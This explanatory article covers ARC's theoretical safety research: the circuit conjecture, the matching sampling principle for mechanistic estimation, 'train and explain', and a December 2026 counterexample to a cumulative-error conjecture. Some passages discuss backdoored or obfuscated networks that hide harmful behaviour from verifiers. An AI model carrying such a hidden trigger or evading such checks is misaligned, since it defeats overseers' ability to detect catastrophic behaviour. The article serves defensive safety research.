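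Applying the conjecture directly would mean building a reversible circuit that encodes a network and a fast program for checking the network's outputs for catastrophes. The circuit would have P exactly when no input leads to a catastrophe. The gate-count test would accept every such circuit of the standard shape, whether the network was safe or dangerous.

The conjecture limits a verifier's mistakes only on random circuits, and a trained network is very far from random. If the verifier accepted a particular network, that would therefore be almost no evidence that the network is safe.

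The conjecture is also stronger than ARC needs in one respect, because it covers every circuit with P, even those that no feasible process could produce. Trained networks come from a feasible process, so a complete record of the training could serve as advice, like a generator's seed, for a verifier with enough time to rerun the training. A refutation based on circuits that nobody can construct would therefore have little bearing on trained networks, and ARC would have less reason to abandon its research than it suggests in its post. But rerunning the training only reproduces the network and does not help predict its behavior on new inputs.

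Finally, the conjecture does not cover how hard it is to find an explanation. Christiano considers finding explanations the riskier of ARC's two bets. One commenter called the plan a bet that P equals NP, and Christiano replied that the two are not really related. An efficient way to find good advice for any circuit would be a startling result in complexity theory, but ARC needs to find such advice only for networks whose training it can observe from the start.

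## The matching sampling principle as a successor

The circuit conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concerns a yes-or-no property that should never arise by luck. But a network's loss and its probability of producing a catastrophic output are numbers. In November 2025 ARC proposed the matching sampling principle for such numbers, replacing the verifier with an estimator. ARC had been trying for years to deduce averages from the structure of computations, but had no standard for when an estimate was good enough, and it chose random sampling as that standard. According to the principle, reasoning from how a computation works, given suitable advice, can produce estimates at least as good as those from running it on random inputs for the same amount of time.

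### From a verifier to an estimator

Let $M_\theta$ be a model with architecture $M$, such as a type of neural network, and parameters $\theta$. It maps an input $x$ to a number, and the goal is to estimate its average output over random inputs. Sampling estimates this by averaging the outputs on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, sampling takes 10,000 runs and has a typical error of one hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

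ARC's first attempt required an estimator with suitable advice $\pi$ to match the running time and error of sampling. This requirement is too easy to meet, because $\pi$ could contain the average and the estimator could print it.

ARC's remedy is to give $M_\theta$ another input, the context $c$, and to ask for the average over $x$ at a randomly chosen $c$. The full principle is that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for every $\theta$ there is advice $\pi$ of length $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

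- $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$;
- its error is no worse than that of sampling, on average over random $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right];$$

- $\mathbb{G}_M$ is mechanistic.

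The advice $\pi$ depends on $\theta$ but not on $c$. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many for $\pi$ to list, but a description of how $M_\theta$ works could help with all of them. Listing the averages remains a loophole for short contexts. With 20 bits there are only about a million, which would easily fit into the advice for a network with a billion weights.

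The error bound is an average over $c$ because accuracy at every $c$ would be too strong a requirement. $M_\theta$ might run $c$ as a program, and the estimator would then have to analyse even the most difficult programs without advice about them.

ARC limits the length of the advice $\pi$ partly so that a training process could update it as quickly as it updates the weights. ARC also appeals to the no-coincidence principle, under which it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than would fit in its own length.

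### What "mechanistic" excludes

Sampling itself would satisfy the principle if $\mathbb{G}_M$ did not have to be mechanistic, so the principle's content depends on the word "mechanistic", which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not defined. In June 2026 ARC's Michael Winer gave a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, to a single neuron, and to any complicated object derived from the network. Hilton (2025) said in *Low probability estimation* that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, but could not yet write a definition for others to apply.

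Winer's example is the share of whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ that have an even number of prime factors. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ otherwise. A sampler estimates the average of $\lambda$ by evaluating it at $m$ random numbers and dividing the sum by $m$. A mechanistic estimator can evaluate the same $m$ numbers, but it starts from the presumption that $\lambda$ is equally often $+1$ and $-1$ and that its values are unrelated. It therefore counts the unevaluated numbers as zero and divides the same sum by $2^{30}$.

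With a million evaluations, the sampler's typical error is 0.001. If the presumption is right, the unevaluated values add up to roughly $\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or about 33,000, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about 0.00003. It would be almost as accurate with no evaluations. But if 60% of numbers had an even number of prime factors, the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero, while the sampler's estimate would show the bias within a few hundred evaluations. ARC claims that such a bias would have a reason, and that the reason could go into the advice. Winer notes that the zero average is a proved theorem, and that the independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

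### A circuit that depends on ten of its hundred inputs

The Alignment Research Center argues for the principle with a circuit that has 100 input bits and one output bit. A simple heuristic estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true share is about 49%. If its $2^{100}$ outputs were independent coin tosses, the share would typically be within about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ of one half, so a gap of 0.01 must have a reason. For example, several gates might share an input. The advice could then specify the shared inputs, and the estimator could correct its estimate without running the circuit.

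Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits, which leaves 1,024 cases instead of $2^{100}$. The share of heads in 1,024 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is unremarkable. The advice here is "only the first ten bits matter". It leaves out the 49% figure, which has no explanation, and the estimator finds that figure by running all 1,024 cases.

If there is time for only $m$ runs, the estimator tries $m$ different cases and assumes that half of the rest give 1. When the 1,024 outputs behave like coin tosses, its expected squared error is

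$$\frac{1024 - m}{4 \times 1024^2},$$

compared with $1/(4m)$ for sampling. The square roots of these give the typical errors.

| Runs | Typical error of sampling | Typical error with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |

The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where the estimator's typical error is half that of sampling. ARC expects many problems to have a similar range of budgets where no mechanistic estimate is much better than sampling, so its general principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because they have so much structure.

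Without the advice, a mechanistic estimator would treat the $2^{100}$ inputs as unrelated. Its estimate would stay at 50% for any feasible number of runs, and sampling would become more accurate after about 2,500 runs. If the true share were 30%, the advice would have to contain more, because the ten relevant bits would not be a sufficient explanation: 30% is almost 13 standard deviations from one half even for 1,024 coin tosses.

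### One estimator for every program

The architecture $M$ can be a universal Turing machine, which is in effect an interpreter that can run any program. The parameters $\theta$ are then the text of a program, which $M_\theta$ runs on $c$ and $x$. ARC stops every run after a million steps so that none goes on forever.

An estimator for this one architecture would essentially solve the problem for all others. A network's weights, together with a fixed description of its architecture, form a program only slightly longer than the weights. One could then estimate the network's average output by giving the universal estimator that program and advice about it. The step limit would have to be higher for large networks, since one run of a billion-weight model takes far more than a million steps.

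ARC also considers a version without advice, in which $\theta$ is empty and $c$ is a random program. The estimator must then converge on the right answer for every program and discover any structure by itself. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold", but it is weaker than it sounds because the bound is an average over programs. A particular program of $\ell$ bits is drawn with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so if outputs are 0 or 1, the bound allows a squared error of up to $2^\ell \varepsilon^2/4$ on that program. This guarantees nothing useful until the estimator has time for about $2^\ell$ runs, which is roughly enough to try every possible explanation of $\ell$ bits, though the estimator would still need a way to recognise a good one.

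The principle also extends to more sophisticated sampling methods. Any randomized method that produces an unbiased estimate can be treated as an architecture whose input $x$ is the method's random choices. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the principle then implies that some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as one run of the method and takes about as long. The argument has a gap, because a method that uses more and more samples counts as a series of different architectures, and the principle does not guarantee a single estimator for all of them. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) conjecture more generally that a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure, provided the mechanistic procedure has access to the process that selected the parameters.

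### Building the explanation during training

The main principle guarantees that advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$, which determines the initial weights and the random choice of training examples, into weights $T(s)$. For every $T$, there must be an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into advice $E(s)$ and takes no longer than $T$, up to a constant factor. The error bound is the same as before, except that $T(s)$ replaces $\theta$, $E(s)$ replaces $\pi$, and both sides are averaged over random seeds as well as random contexts.

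Because $E$ has the seed, it can follow every step of the training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. If $E$ takes as long as $T$, the total compute for training doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The main principle is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so $T$ can pick the worst possible weights and $E$ can pick the most helpful advice.

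This version is also ARC's answer to obfuscation, which could hide a network's structure from anyone who has only the finished weights. If $T$ trains a network and then obfuscates it, $E$ can put the original network into the advice. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. There may be no efficient way to tell whether a finished network has a backdoor, but an algorithm that followed the training could point to it. This does not help with a model of unknown origin, because no record of its training exists.

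Train and explain does not fully solve finding explanations either. It guarantees that a suitable $E$ exists for each $T$, but someone still has to find it, which is the riskier of ARC's two bets.

### Whether the advice must be checkable

The verifier in the circuit conjecture must reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives. The matching sampling principle requires only that the right advice lead to an accurate estimate, so false advice may lead to any estimate.

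ARC gives two reasons for not requiring the estimator to check its advice. First, in the train-and-explain version, the error bound already guarantees accuracy on average over seeds, as long as the advice comes from $E$. Second, some correct advice has no short proof. Suppose $T$ tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. Purely by luck, that output will be nearly five standard deviations above the value one would estimate from the network's structure. $E$ can record that $T$ selected an unusually lucky setting, but the estimator has no quick way to confirm it.

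Checkable advice would require a larger budget, with a running time of

$$O\!\left(\frac{|\theta|}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right).$$

To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose every setting of $\theta$ gives a completely different random function. There are $2^{|\theta|}$ settings, and the most extreme of them has an average about $\sqrt{1.4\,|\theta|}$ standard deviations from the expected value. An estimator that cannot accept such a chance deviation on the basis of the advice alone needs about $|\theta|$ times as many runs to match sampling's accuracy. For a billion 16-bit weights the factor is 16 billion, and ARC does not expect to have enough compute for that.

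To apply the principle to property P, let $M_\theta$ output 1 on inputs that break P and 0 on the others. If a circuit has P, the output is always 0 and its variance is zero, so the estimate must be exactly 0. For a typical random circuit, the right estimate is about $2^{-n}$. The advice therefore has to account for the difference, much as advice in the circuit conjecture has to make the verifier accept. But the principle also permits false advice to produce an estimate of 0 for random circuits, so such an estimator would not provide the verifier that the circuit conjecture needs. About 37% of circuits that ignore their first $n$ bits have P by chance, and their advice must include the chance outcome as well as the structure.

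### Compression as a route to an estimator

The Alignment Research Center has outlined one way to build a universal estimator. It calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to its length and then run it. The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible.
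2. For any other program, use an efficient compression as the advice. Check that it reconstructs the program, then apply the estimator from step 1 to the compression.

If the program can't be compressed further, the estimator from step 1 is accurate. The hope is that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also allow the program to be compressed.

Irrelevant regularities caused mistakes in the compression verifier described earlier because it accepted any compressible circuit. They do no harm under the matching sampling principle. If a circuit's last ten layers repeat its first ten, the circuit can be compressed into a shorter program with the same average output, but the estimator still has to work out that average.

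The first step is the hard one because a method that works for nearly all random programs might still fail on a few whose only short descriptions take too long to decode. The compression verifier has the same problem.

AlphaZero is a realistic example of the same difficulty. The short program that recreates it has to repeat the whole training, so it is not an efficient compression either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore suggests adding longer but faster programs to the advice. The aim is to treat an unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other distribution, an idea related to sophistication, so that methods for random networks apply. ARC does not know whether a training process could find such compressions as it runs.

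### Results for random and partly trained networks

The clearest successes involve random problems, which have no parameters $\theta$ and need no advice. One such problem is to estimate the probability that a random vector lies on the positive side of each of $k$ random planes through the origin. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a method that adds one plane at a time, each time replacing the exact function with the best polynomial approximation of limited degree. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports that this approach roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for planes and for counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas. It is further behind sampling for permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s.

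Wu and colleagues study random multilayer perceptrons, which alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a fixed function to each result. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Their method calculates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants of each layer's values from those of the layer before, without running the network. For a network with $n$ values per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ for a comparable error, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$ and the fixed functions are polynomials.

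In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using the computing power needed for 5,695 samples. Sampling with the same computing power would almost always have returned zero. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep or very narrow random networks. The Alignment Research Center has launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms.

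In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. He expects the inductive step, from one stage of training to the next, to be much harder. ARC's partial result on training concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and the second is trained. Cumulant propagation fails here because training can make the high-order statistics the largest. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial whose coefficients come from the advice. The average output then depends on an infinite sum built from those coefficients. In November 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate sizes.

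Evidence from fully trained networks is less favourable. Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Their method based on the model's internal values beat simple sampling but lost to importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for this bias. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which advice has to describe structure. The successes so far therefore support the principle mainly where there is little or nothing to explain.

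### The counterexample of December 2026

ARC had hoped to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a formal condition. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had been studying one such condition, finite cumulative squared error, for about six months. They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves it, and so does strictly better than sampling. On December 4, 2026, they reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the condition does not work in general.

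This quantity adds up an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows, from one run's worth of computation to two, three and so on. After $t$ runs, sampling has an expected squared error of the variance divided by $t$, so its total is the variance times

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \cdots,$$

which is infinite. The sum grows slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million runs and 28 after a trillion. An error that shrank like $1/(t\,(\ln t)^2)$ would have a finite total, so the conjecture asked for only a logarithmic speedup.

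The circuit that depends on ten bits shows why this seemed reasonable. With the advice, each run settles one independent contribution to the average, so the error reaches zero after 1,024 runs. The squared errors therefore add up to about 1/8, and the total would still be about 1/8 if the circuit depended on 50 bits.

ARC found estimators with a finite total for several problems:

- the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula whose clauses each have $k$ terms;
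- the result of multiplying random multidimensional tables of numbers together and summing over their shared indices;
- the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, even in the worst case.

An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample as part of a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. ARC has published only a short summary, which GPT-6 Astra generated. The construction has $B$ layers of random maps, each of which sends $B$ states to $B$ states. An input selects a starting state and one map in each layer. Applying these maps in order leads to a final state, and the output depends on which half of the states contains it.

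Following a path directly takes $B$ steps. A faster method is to calculate stretches of path in advance, starting from a fixed state at every layer. The evaluation then follows the input's own path until it meets one of these stretches, and jumps to the end of that stretch. If $B$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million, each stretch covers 65,536 layers, and the search for one stops after 4,096 steps. The whole evaluation then takes on the order of 65,000 batches of look-ups instead of a million steps, and it rarely fails. Reducing the computation needed for each run makes sampling harder to beat, because the conjecture compares the two methods using equal amounts of computation.

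The counterexample, which ARC verified in the proof checker Lean, disproves a random-oracle version of the conjecture, in which only the number of look-ups counts. The main conjecture of ARC's paper concerns computing time. ARC now considers it very likely false, though a complete disproof may need a hardness assumption. ARC believes the counterexample reveals a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording.

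The matching sampling principle still stands, because an estimator that only matches sampling satisfies it even though its cumulative error is infinite. The circuit conjecture is also unaffected, since it involves no comparison with sampling. In *returning to arc*, Christiano attributed to ARC a stronger belief, the "bold conjecture" that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. Read literally, this conjecture is now very doubtful.

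Finite cumulative error would have been an imperfect substitute for "mechanistic" even if the conjecture had been true. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often achieve it, but they infer unseen outputs from seen ones. Hilton and colleagues still find strict outperformance a useful target for AI systems that search for estimators, but they no longer prioritize this line of research. The work took about a person-year, which they call a strategic mistake because it was predictable that AI systems would probably solve such a formal problem soon. ARC has since moved effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

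ARC treats the result as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. That may slightly understate the evidence, because the stronger conjecture also rested on an appealing intuition about structure and a list of mostly random problems in which it held. The weaker principle is safer partly because it claims less, and partly because nobody can prove that every mechanistic estimator fails on some problem until "mechanistic" is defined.
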